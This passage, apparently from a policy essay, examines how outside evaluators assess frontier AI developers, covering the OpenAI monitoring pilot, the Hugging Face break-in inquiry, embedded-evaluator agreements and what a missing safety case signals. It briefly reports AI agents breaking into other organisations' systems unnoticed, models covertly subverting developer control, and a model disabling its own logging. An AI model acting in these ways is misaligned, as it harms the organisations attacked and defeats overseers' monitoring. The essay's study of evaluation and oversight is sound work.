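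Such work can still be effective under supervision. Charnock and colleagues point out that a state may send representatives to accompany international nuclear inspectors, and that the European Central Bank's inspectors get read-only access to a bank's systems and a lockable room. Developers can reasonably ask for similar protection. But an escort who hears every question also learns what the evaluator suspects, and employees may speak less freely with an escort present.

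METR and Redwood Research, both safety non-profits, each sent one researcher to a closely supervised pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August 2026. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the two organisations could not independently disclose the redactions.

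These terms produced a useful report for OpenAI but left outsiders relying on its goodwill. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches, so the public has only OpenAI's statement. The pilot covered the system as it stood on and before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding the system while the evaluators worked.

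### The Hugging Face inquiry

The same two organisations also investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face, with a team of two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI first planned for two days on site, but the investigation grew to six days over three visits.

Reuters reports that the researchers noticed gaps in the transcripts OpenAI had given them and received a more complete set only on their last visit. If they had stopped after the planned two days, they would have drawn their conclusions from an incomplete record. They had also asked OpenAI how it had put the datasets together, which evaluators should ask about any records they did not collect themselves.

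According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators also could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They could read what the agents had written, but could not test whether the same model would do the same again in a similar situation, or whether a small change would have stopped it. This makes it much harder to say why the agents acted as they did, because a transcript may be consistent with several motives, and experiments are the obvious way to decide between them.

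There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details.

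When investigators delegate transcript reading to AI agents, findings that something happened are fairly safe, but findings that something did not happen, or happened in a certain share of cases, deserve less trust. If an agent finds a transcript in which a model discusses the break-in, a human can confirm this by reading it, but confirming that no other transcript contains such a discussion requires reading all the rest. To estimate how much the agents missed, investigators can read a random sample of transcripts themselves.

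OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, and METR and Redwood edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. They also disclosed that, when drafting, editing and redacting the report, they took account of the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident.

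They were honest to disclose this, and the worry is reasonable, but readers then have to allow for some softening that a list of redactions would not show. An evaluator could avoid much of this difficulty by settling its conclusions in writing before the developer sees a draft, then publishing a log of any later changes in emphasis.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host embedded evaluators who could publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. But two people familiar with the negotiations that followed told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately characterise all its discussions. OpenAI said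 it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

Ten days later Anthropic announced its agreement with METR. Six METR employees now have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to the French technology site Clubic, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. To prevent leaks, METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see this team's work.

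OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms for Apollo and Transluce are detailed enough to compare with METR's at Anthropic. Apollo's appear in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and in extracts quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Transluce set out its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

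| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Four claims about whether models covertly work against their developers, for agreed models and periods | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and, usually, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds because of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property | Anything beyond the agreed material, unless OpenAI approves a request |
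| Staff contact | Broad, with encouragement to share | Staff whom OpenAI has authorised; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Redaction | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Veto | None | None over conclusions, but a restriction on findings from interviews | None over its report, except that it cannot publish results on internal-only models |
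| Reporting the limits | METR can publicly dispute redactions without revealing their content | Apollo can explain how redactions and declined attestations affect its conclusions | Transluce can report which requests OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

METR's scope at Anthropic is the widest. Scope matters because an evaluator allowed to examine only agreed claims can find out whether they are true, but may never learn what the developer left out.

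Apollo's four claims are that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The fourth claim supports the second and third, because clean test results and clean records of internal use are weaker evidence if a model can hide the reasoning behind an attempt. Apollo would do well to test the fourth claim first.

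Transluce will see safety case documentation, raw chains of thought and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. The models that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's internal tests, and Transluce could not include a finding about a similar model in its public report. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings and can act on them, including any that aren't published. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access, Transluce can raise the dispute with OpenAI's executives and then with that committee.

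The redaction rule for Transluce is also broad. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so "other non-public information" could cover most of the evidence. The rule's effect will depend largely on how often OpenAI uses it.

METR's work at OpenAI is far narrower than its work at Anthropic. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards. Within that run, it can set its own priorities, sample saved versions of the model and read monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

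The two companies agreed to different things, and doubts about METR's competence or discretion cannot easily explain the difference, since METR is the evaluator at both.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, this is mostly supplementation, because Goodfire is adding expertise to OpenAI's process more than checking OpenAI's claims.

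Anthropic treats its less established partners more strictly than it treats METR. It has three tiers of access, and only METR is in the highest. An evaluator in the lowest tier carries out narrow investigations and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Apollo and Transluce therefore have more freedom to publish their work with OpenAI than SecureBio has to publish its work with Anthropic.

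### Apollo's rule on interviews

Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo can ask OpenAI to attest to this. If OpenAI does, Apollo can publish it. Apollo can also look for a gap in the monitoring records and publish what it finds. If OpenAI declines and the records are missing, Apollo can report only that it asked for an attestation on a relevant point, that OpenAI declined, and that Apollo's conclusion about monitoring is weaker as a result.

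Requiring confirmation protects both OpenAI and Apollo's readers from employees' mistakes. Employees misremember things, repeat rumours and sometimes describe a system that a colleague replaced months ago. But the rule also lets the company keep an accurate finding out of the report, because some true facts leave no record. Asking for the attestation may also reveal who talked, especially if only three people worked on the monitor that weekend.

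A company's refusal to attest to a safety claim is stronger evidence against the claim if the company readily signs true statements. Suppose it would sign 95% of the true safety claims that an evaluator puts to it, and mistakenly sign 20% of the false ones. A reader who is 50% confident in a claim should drop to about 6% when the company declines to sign it. If the company has cautious lawyers and signs only 40% of true claims and 10% of false ones, the same refusal should lower the reader's confidence only to 40%. A company that wants its refusals to look innocent therefore has a reason to refuse often.

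This calculation applies to claims that would reassure the reader, such as "the monitor ran all weekend". If the claim is embarrassing, a refusal to attest to it might instead suggest that it is true. So Apollo should, as far as its agreement allows, report what kind of claim it asked OpenAI to attest to and how many attestations OpenAI gave and declined in total. "OpenAI declined two of 30 requests, both about monitoring" would be much more informative than "OpenAI declined to attest to some matters".

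### Is this employee-like access?

Critics of OpenAI's agreements, some of them former employees, think the company has retreated from Altman's promise. Von Arx told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that the company has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate.

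OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, and it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, its head of frontier assurance, called the access deep and said it covers some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

The critics are right about the promise. Transluce, which has reason to be polite to its host, wrote that its own access "is not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. The lack of standards does not explain the shortfall, because Altman had chosen the standard himself and Anthropic had given METR something close to it a month earlier. There are also published proposals to work from, such as the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum operating conditions, which Transluce plans to use when it documents the terms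 it worked under.

OpenAI's better argument for starting small is that it had hosted very few outsiders in this way, and a short pilot can reveal practical problems before a longer assessment begins. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which is supposed to include information on how test results affect release decisions. If that happens, the November terms will look like a cautious first step.

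Charnock and colleagues recommend a more demanding approach, in which assessments run continuously and cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls on them and the alignment of models. They also recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter and that a named senior employee answer for the company's response. They accept periodic reviews, with extra investigations after serious incidents, only as an interim approach. Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks are one-off periods, and a model that OpenAI trains afterwards may get no such examination.

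Thezvi instead complains that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, though they may reveal lapses incidentally. If OpenAI promises, for example, to monitor all agents that can change its training code, no assessor is responsible for checking whether it does.

### The three dismissals

Shortly before the November announcement, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face inquiry. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for its outside investigators.

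According to thezvi, OpenAI's stated reason was that the researchers had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. The researchers' public statements focus on access. Mikita Balesni wrote that in the week of his departure he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Altman had already promised the access, and Balesni said nobody had a good answer. Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

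These accounts may be compatible, since the researchers may have broken a rule on sharing information and also be right about the promise. An outsider cannot judge the dismissals without knowing what the researchers shared, with whom, and what the rules allowed at the time.

Employees who see colleagues lose their jobs for giving information to outsiders will probably be careful about talking to evaluators, even when the company has approved the conversation. Evaluators can ask the company for a written rule on what employees may tell them and a promise not to punish anyone who follows it. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions for evaluators, including protection from retaliation.

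### Who pays, and who can say no

The argument about independence is partly about money. METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it access and tokens, the units they use to measure model usage. Transluce is not taking payment for its pilot either, but OpenAI will cover its computing costs and provide devices and workspace.

Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Anthropic says its evaluators should not depend on it financially, yet it pays Accenture directly for the first phase of an assessment by Accenture and its AI business, Faculty. Anthropic says government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such work. Anthropic and Accenture also each plan to invest at least $1 billion in the area over five years. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. That is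 true, but it does not explain why people should trust an evaluator whose parent company has so much business at stake with the developer.

Goodfire's case is more ambiguous. Thezvi cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal could be a sign of independence, but a start-up that may want OpenAI as a customer or a buyer has a reason not to embarrass it. Goodfire's work might well make OpenAI's models safer, but readers should treat it as technical help and give its favourable findings less weight than those of an evaluator with no commercial interest in OpenAI.

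David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics doubt METR's independence from Anthropic because both have links to the AI safety movement. Shared beliefs can lead evaluators to ask the same questions as the developer and miss the same things. These beliefs do not obviously make METR lenient, since people who worry about catastrophic risk have a reason to look hard for it, and METR's reviews have repeatedly exposed errors in Anthropic's evidence. They might still lead METR to be more charitable to Anthropic than to a rival whose motives it trusts less. Using the same questions and grading for every developer would help readers detect such a bias.

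An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still depends on it for access. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost". The remark in the Hugging Face inquiry about deterring developers suggests that she is right, because the pressure METR and Redwood felt did not depend on OpenAI's money.

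A developer's control over an evaluator's staffing is less worrying if it is narrow. Transluce employees need OpenAI's approval to work on site, and OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. States must similarly consent to the designation of each international nuclear inspector. But a developer could use such a power to exclude someone who had criticised it. Evaluators can guard against this by reporting how many people the developer rejected and on which of the permitted grounds.

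Some protections against leaks could make the dependence worse. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed preventing evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would make leaks between developers less likely, but an evaluator that can work at only one company has more to lose if that company ends the arrangement. A cooling-off period would carry less of this risk. US law makes certain senior bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised, and Charnock and colleagues suggest similar limits on evaluators who want to join a developer's competitors. Applying the limit to jobs at the developer itself would also remove one reason for evaluators to be lenient with it.

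## What a missing safety case does and does not show

An evaluator may negotiate for weeks and still end up with no safety case. It is then easy to confuse three claims:

- The evaluator has not seen a safety case.
- The developer does not have one.
- The system is unsafe.

An evaluator who has not seen a safety case cannot conclude that none exists, because the developer may have shown it only to its board, a regulator or another evaluator. Nor does the lack of a safety case show that a system is unsafe. Certified aircraft are usually safe without one, and losing the only copy of a sound safety case would not make a model less safe.

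A missing safety case can still be evidence of safety problems. The offshore operator who spent £6 million on shutdown valves discovered the problem while preparing a safety case, and a developer that never prepares one may miss similar problems. The strength of this evidence is hard to judge, but a well-known argument in economics implies that it is very strong.

### Why silence might mean the worst

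Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller cannot lie but can say as little as he likes. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because with three apples he could have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", there must be exactly six, because with seven he would have made more money by saying "at least seven". So he might as well state the true number.

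Economists call this "unravelling". The sellers with the best products disclose first, to stand out from the rest. The next best then have the same reason to disclose, until only the worst stay silent. Grossman added that this should happen even when the seller is a monopolist who will never see the customer again.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result with a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and can conceal any of them but not misreport them. The salesman can always show everything, in which case the buyer values the product correctly. The salesman therefore conceals data only if the buyer will then value the product at least as highly, so buyers never undervalue a product. Because a buyer who understands the salesman's motives is right on average, buyers can't overvalue products either, and the salesman gains nothing by concealing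 data.

By this argument, an AI developer with a convincing safety case would show it, so a developer that shows nothing has either no safety case or a terrible one.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then reports the most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst one reported. A reader could treat system cards the same way. If a developer ran 30 tests of a safeguard and reported eight, a suspicious reader would assume that the safeguard did no better on any of the other 22 than on the worst of the eight. This may be too harsh, since the developer might have left out tests that were broken or repetitive, but the chance that it left out worse results is a good reason to ask how many tests it ran.

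### Where the argument fails for AI

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind unravelling and describes many markets in which it doesn't happen. Restaurants, for example, have usually disclosed their hygiene reports only when regulators made them. Several of the assumptions fail badly for AI developers.

One assumption is that disclosure costs nothing. Suppose instead that it costs the seller 10, that product quality ranges from 0 to 100 with every level equally common, and that buyers pay whatever they expect the quality to be. If all sellers with products below 20 stay silent, their products have an average quality of 10 and sell for 10. A seller with a product of quality 20 would also keep 10 after disclosing, so only sellers with products above 20 gain by disclosing. If disclosure costs 30, this cut-off rises to 60, and the average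 quality of silent sellers' products rises to 30. At a cost of 50, nobody gains by disclosing, and buyers learn nothing from silence.

For AI developers, the main drawback of publishing a safety case may be that it helps attackers or people suing the company. This risk can be as great for a careful developer as for a careless one. It may even be greater, because a careful developer has more safeguards to describe and has probably written down more of its doubts. A seller with good results today may also fear having to disclose worse ones later, as Dranove and Jin mention. Anthropic raised its published rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" within a year, and a developer watching the reaction might prefer never to have started publishing.

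Unravelling also requires outsiders to know that the seller has something to disclose. Milgrom says that his buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, considers company managers whose investors can't verify such a statement. Because some managers have no information, those with bad news can keep quiet and pass for uninformed.

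Suppose that four out of ten AI developers never wrote a safety case, three wrote convincing ones, and three wrote ones that contain alarming admissions. If only the three with convincing safety cases publish, seven developers are silent, and the chance that a given silent developer is hiding something alarming is three in seven, or 43%. This is a serious possibility, but far from the near-certainty that Grossman's argument suggests. Developers that never wrote a safety case make silence less suspicious, which benefits those hiding an alarming one.

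A developer may also be silent because it does not know how safe its own model is. Grossman's seller knows how many apples he has, but Anthropic did not know for months that its models had broken into other organisations' systems.

Another assumption is that customers will pay for any improvement in quality. They do pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes in their work. But if a model helps somebody start an epidemic, nearly all the victims will be people who never bought it, so most customers have little reason to pay more for a good safety case. A developer with strong evidence that its model poses little catastrophic risk may therefore earn almost nothing by publishing it.

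Sellers sometimes withhold even good news because publishing it would make them look insecure. Harbaugh and To (2005), in *False Modesty*, find that when the audience already has some information about the sender, the worst senders with good news gain the most from reporting it, so reporting it can look bad. They tested this on academics' use of titles such as "Dr" and "Professor" in voicemail greetings and course syllabi. A leading developer might likewise see arguing that a minor model is harmless as beneath it. I doubt this explains much of the silence about the most capable models, because convincing safety cases for them are still rare enough to be impressive.

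Grossman discusses how a seller can offer a warranty against breakdown when a product's quality is too expensive to describe or verify. Buyers can then be suspicious of any seller who offers less than a full warranty. This could work for a coding agent that deletes a customer's files, but not for a catastrophe that kills thousands of people, because no company could pay for the damage and those killed could not claim compensation.

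### What people conclude from silence

Even where the other assumptions hold, unravelling happens only if readers are sceptical. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in laboratory experiments using a simple game. A sender has private information and decides whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acts on the disclosure or the silence. The researchers also asked senders how they expected receivers to act, and asked receivers what they believed.

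Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' expectations about receivers were accurate on average, and senders who expected less scepticism withheld more.

A small example shows why the unravelling stops when receivers guess too high about silent senders. A sender holds a number from one to five and wants the receiver to guess high. Senders with a three, four or five disclose it, and those with a one or a two stay silent, so the average number behind a silence is 1.5. If receivers guess 2.5, senders with a one or a two both do better by staying silent. If receivers guess 1.5, senders with a two do better by disclosing, and soon only those with a one are silent.

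Disclosure does not solve the problem if senders can make their reports hard to read. In a later experiment, reported in *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2022) required senders to report truthfully but let them choose how complicated to make the report. Senders used complicated reports more than half the time, and profited because receivers made systematic mistakes in reading them. The researchers suggest that receivers either didn't realise the complexity was strategic or overestimated their ability to cope with it. A long system card can be complicated simply because the tests are, but the effect on a hurried reader may be similar.

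Professional evaluators have more time than participants in a laboratory game, and more practice at doubting what companies tell them. But they lack the repeated feedback that may make people more sceptical. Someone who eats food from a restaurant that withheld information may learn why that same night, while an evaluator who is refused a safety case may never find out what it contained.

How a sceptical evaluator interprets a developer's silence should depend on how other readers respond to it. If most readers assume that a silent developer is average, developers with mediocre safety cases will keep them private, so silence suggests a safety case that is below average but not necessarily terrible. If most readers don't care about safety cases, even developers with excellent ones have no commercial reason to publish them, so silence suggests very little.

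### What silence is worth in numbers

How much an evaluator should conclude when a developer has published no safety case depends on how often developers with and without an adequate one would publish a document. Suppose an evaluator is initially 60% confident that a developer has an adequate safety case. Suppose also that 50% of developers with an adequate safety case publish it, and 10% of those without one publish something that looks adequate.

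In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, 60 have an adequate safety case, and 30 of them don't publish it. The other 40 don't have an adequate one, and 36 of them publish nothing. So 30 of the 66 developers that don't publish a safety case have an adequate one. If a developer in this group hasn't published a safety case, an evaluator's confidence that it has an adequate one should fall from 60% to about 45%.

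If developers rarely publish safety cases, the absence of a published one is much weaker evidence that a developer lacks an adequate safety case. If 5% of developers with an adequate safety case publish it, and 1% of the others publish something that passes for one, non-publication lowers the evaluator's confidence only to 59%. But if the evaluator makes a confidential request that 90% of the first group and only 10% of the second would meet, a refusal lowers its confidence to 14%. The table adds two less clear-cut cases. All the rates are made up because nobody has measured the real ones.

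| What happened | Would supply a document if they had an adequate case | Would supply one that passes if they didn't | Confidence that an adequate case exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer published nothing, and publication is common | 50% | 10% | 45% |
| Developer published nothing, and publication is rare | 5% | 1% | 59% |
| Developer refused a stranger who offered no confidentiality | 20% | 5% | 56% |
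| Developer refused a fair, confidential request | 90% | 10% | 14% |
| Developer never answered a fair request, and 30% of such requests go astray | 63% | 7% | 37% |

A developer's silence is more informative after a fair request, because a fair request removes most of the innocent reasons for silence. A request is fair if it reaches the right person, asks for something specific, allows enough time and offers to protect secrets. If an evaluator demands the full document within days, for publication, a refusal will probably reveal little about the developer, because companies generally refuse such demands.

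With the same numbers, if the developer supplies a document, the evaluator's confidence that the safety case is adequate should rise from 60% to 93%, because 54 of the 58 developers that would supply one have an adequate safety case. An evaluator that treats a refusal as proof of a cover-up and a disclosure as public relations is being inconsistent, because if one answer would lower its confidence, the other has to raise it.

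As with attestations, a refusal means more from a developer that usually agrees to requests. Anthropic let METR read its unredacted pilot report, so if Anthropic refused a similar request for a new model, that would be more worrying than a refusal from a company that refuses everyone. This is somewhat unfair to the more open company, which attracts more suspicion when it refuses, though it also gets more credit when it agrees.

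These figures differ from the probability that the model is safe. Suppose that 95% of models with an adequate safety case are safe enough to release, and that 80% of those without one are also safe enough, because many models are not very dangerous and some developers are careful but write little down. If a refusal bears on safety only through what it indicates about the safety case, refusing the fair request in the table lowers the evaluator's confidence that the model is safe from 89% to 82%. The refusal is strong evidence that the developer lacks an adequate safety case, but only modest evidence that the model is dangerous.

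### When courts hold missing evidence against someone

Courts have long dealt with people who withhold evidence. In the 1722 English case Armory v Delamirie, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop, where an apprentice removed the stones and the goldsmith refused to return them. The chief justice told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them. This put the goldsmith in much the same position as Grossman's apple seller, except that the pressure to disclose came from a judge.

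When a court infers that missing evidence was unfavourable to the party that failed to produce it, lawyers call this an adverse inference. The rules vary by country and by kind of evidence, but courts commonly consider whether the party controlled the evidence, whether it had a duty to keep or produce it, and whether it has a good excuse. American federal courts apply a particularly strict test to lost electronic records. A judge may tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of them, rather than that it was careless.

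Control is easy to apply to AI because the developer usually has the only copies of its test results and internal reviews. But if another company built the test environment, as Irregular did for Anthropic, the developer may not have the logs that the evaluator wants.

Developers have a duty to write or keep safety documents only in some cases. The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 create some of these duties. If a developer can't produce a document it was required to have, something has gone wrong. A court would find it much harder to blame a developer for lacking a safety case it never had to write. Voluntary promises fall somewhere in between, though one as vague as "when available and feasible" adds very little to the case against a developer.

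Developers usually cite security when they withhold a safety case, and this is often the real reason. Security becomes a weaker explanation if the developer still refuses after the evaluator has offered to read the document on site. But the developer may have another good reason, such as a contract with a supplier, so the evaluator should ask before assuming bad faith.

English courts add a condition that evaluators should probably adopt. In Wisniewski v Central Manchester Health Authority (1998), the Court of Appeal held that a judge may draw an adverse inference from a witness's absence only if there is already some evidence, however weak, on the point. The absence can only strengthen an existing case. If a system card reports that a model sometimes disabled its own logging, and the developer refuses to share how often its monitor caught this, the refusal adds to an existing worry about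 the monitor. If the developer refuses to share anything at all but there is no sign of trouble, it is harder to base a particular accusation on the refusal.

The comparison with courts is also seriously limited because an evaluator can't order a developer to do anything. A judge can order a party to produce a document, then read it in private and decide whether the party's reason for withholding it is genuine. By the time a court draws an adverse inference, the party has usually had a fair hearing and a clear warning. An evaluator can also give a developer a clear warning before drawing such an inference.

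### Should absence count against the developer?

Some people think an evaluator should treat a missing safety case only as a limit on its evidence, much as a financial auditor reports records it could not obtain. The evaluator knows that it requested a document and did not receive it, but it is guessing at the developer's motive. The rates in the table are also guesses, so publishing "14%" may make a hunch look like a measurement. Readers who know the developer better can draw their own conclusions from an accurate record.

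Punishing developers for having no safety case could also lead them to write bad ones, which is easy to do. The Nimrod's safety case was arguably more dangerous than having none, because people relied on it. Punishing only developers that withhold a safety case would create a different problem. Dranove and Jin describe research showing that firms may collect less information if they have to disclose whatever they find. A drug company, for example, might run fewer studies of side effects. Similarly, a developer might never write a safety case, so that it won't have to explain why it withheld an unfavourable one.

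Three arguments support counting a missing safety case against the developer. First, if evaluators treat silence as neutral, a developer with a poor safety case does best by hiding it. Unravelling, in which developers disclose so that readers won't assume the worst, happens only because readers are suspicious of silence, so evaluators who treat it as neutral help keep bad news hidden. Second, the developer can confirm in an afternoon whether a safety case exists, while an outsider might spend months on tests and still not know. Third, if refusals really are much more common among developers without an adequate safety case, an evaluator who leaves this out withholds relevant evidence from readers.

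I think a missing safety case is grounds for suspicion when the developer has received a fair request for one, but usually not otherwise. A developer with a good safety case has a strong incentive to show it, but its failure to do so is suspicious only if it could reasonably have shown it. Before anyone has made such a request, the absence is stronger evidence about the industry's habits than about the developer.

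If a developer refuses a fair request for its safety case, the evaluator should treat the refusal as evidence against the claim that an adequate safety case exists, but only as weak evidence that the model is unsafe. The evaluator should be no more lenient with a developer that admits it never wrote a safety case than with one that wrote one and withheld it, or developers will learn not to write them. A developer that admits it has none should get credit for honesty, but that does not replace the missing safety argument.

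### Who has to prove what

A person deciding whether to release a model has to consider both how likely it is to be safe and how bad it would be to release an unsafe model or withhold a safe one.

Suppose that releasing an unsafe model would be 1,000 times as bad as delaying a safe one. Release then has a lower expected harm than delay only if the decision-maker is more than about 99.9% confident that the model is safe. In the example above, the evaluator was 89% confident before the refusal and 82% confident afterwards, both far below that threshold.

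So when the stakes are this high, nobody has to work out what the developer's silence means. If the burden of proof is on the developer, it has to supply an argument good enough to raise confidence to 99.9%, and it has supplied none. This holds even if the developer has an excellent reason for withholding its safety case and is entitled to do so, because that does not oblige anyone to act as though they had read it.

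If the burden of proof is on someone else, the same evidence leads to the opposite result. Suppose a government wants a court to order a model off the market and has to prove that the model is more likely than not unsafe. After the refusal, the chance that the model is unsafe is 18%, so the government loses. An evaluator could hold the same view of the model in both situations.

Interpreting the silence matters most when the stakes are moderate. If a wrong release would be only five times as bad as a wrong delay, the decision-maker needs to be about 83% confident that the model is safe before approving its release. Confidence was 89% before the refusal and 82% after it, so the refusal would change the decision from release to delay.

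The required confidence depends on how the harm from releasing an unsafe model compares with the harm from delaying a safe one. It is reasonable to object that requiring 99.9% confidence could keep nearly every advanced model off the market, including ones that would save lives. Barrett and colleagues noted that nobody can demonstrate extremely low failure rates by testing alone. But if delaying a medical model would lead to many deaths, the ratio of the two harms is much lower than 1,000 to one, and a weaker safety case might be enough. The developer should then have to argue for the lower ratio too, with evidence of the model's benefits.

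Outsiders can rarely make an AI developer justify a model's safety before release, because the developer usually decides for itself whether to release the model. Customers have more power to do this than evaluators. A hospital, for example, can refuse to connect a model to its patient records until it has seen an adequate safety argument for that use. It does not have to show that the model is dangerous or that the developer has anything to hide.

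## What can be verified without the developer's documents

An evaluator that never receives a safety case can still list the claims such a case would have to contain and check them against other evidence. The case for releasing a typical frontier model depends on the model's capabilities, its resistance to misuse, its behavior in ordinary use, the developer's internal monitoring of it, the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), what it learned in training, and who decided to release it. Outsiders can learn a good deal about the model's behavior but much less about the developer's practices, such as monitoring and security.

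### Where outside evidence comes from

Public documents are the easiest source to obtain, and they commit the developer to statements that later evidence may contradict. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely gives a test's exact conditions or reveals whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Most third-party assessments rely on such information and on publicly available products, an approach the paper calls valuable but insufficient.

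An evaluator needs only an account to test a model through its public interface, and can publish its findings without asking the developer. But Charnock and colleagues point out in their January 2026 paper on external access that a released model's safeguards can hide its full capabilities, that query limits may leave too few results for reliable statistics, and that any harm may have already begun because the model is on sale. Developers sometimes give evaluators deeper access to a model before release, even if they share few documents about it.

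Incident records include news reports, victims' accounts and the developer's own disclosures. They show what a model has done outside the laboratory, but only if someone noticed it. The break-ins by Claude models, for example, went unnoticed for months.

Court filings can contain evidence that a company would not publish itself. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, describes a growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits against companies including OpenAI and Google. The lawsuits allege that the companies' chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm by users who later killed themselves. A complaint is one side's account, so an evaluator should give more weight to sworn testimony and internal records that the company had to hand over.

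Outsiders may learn less from regulators' orders. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. Outsiders could infer from the order that officials were worried, but could not tell from it whether the concern was justified.

Current and former employees can describe things that no test would reveal, such as an argument about whether to release a model. But most of them saw only part of what happened, some have grievances, and others may be afraid to speak. The Future of Life Institute rates the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable, but says that the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. If employees at such a company don't complain, that is little reassurance.

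### What outsiders can establish about each claim

The table below applies to closed models, whose weights the developer has not released, and to evaluators with no special access.

| Claim about | Checkable from outside | Partly checkable | Not checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Whether the released model does a dangerous task in a test | The most it could do with better prompts, tools or further training | What unreleased models can do |
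| Resistance to misuse | Whether a particular attack gets past the safeguards | How much skill and time a typical attacker would need | How many real attackers the developer fails to notice |
| Behaviour in ordinary use | Whether a reported failure can happen again | How common such failures are | What happens in private or classified use |
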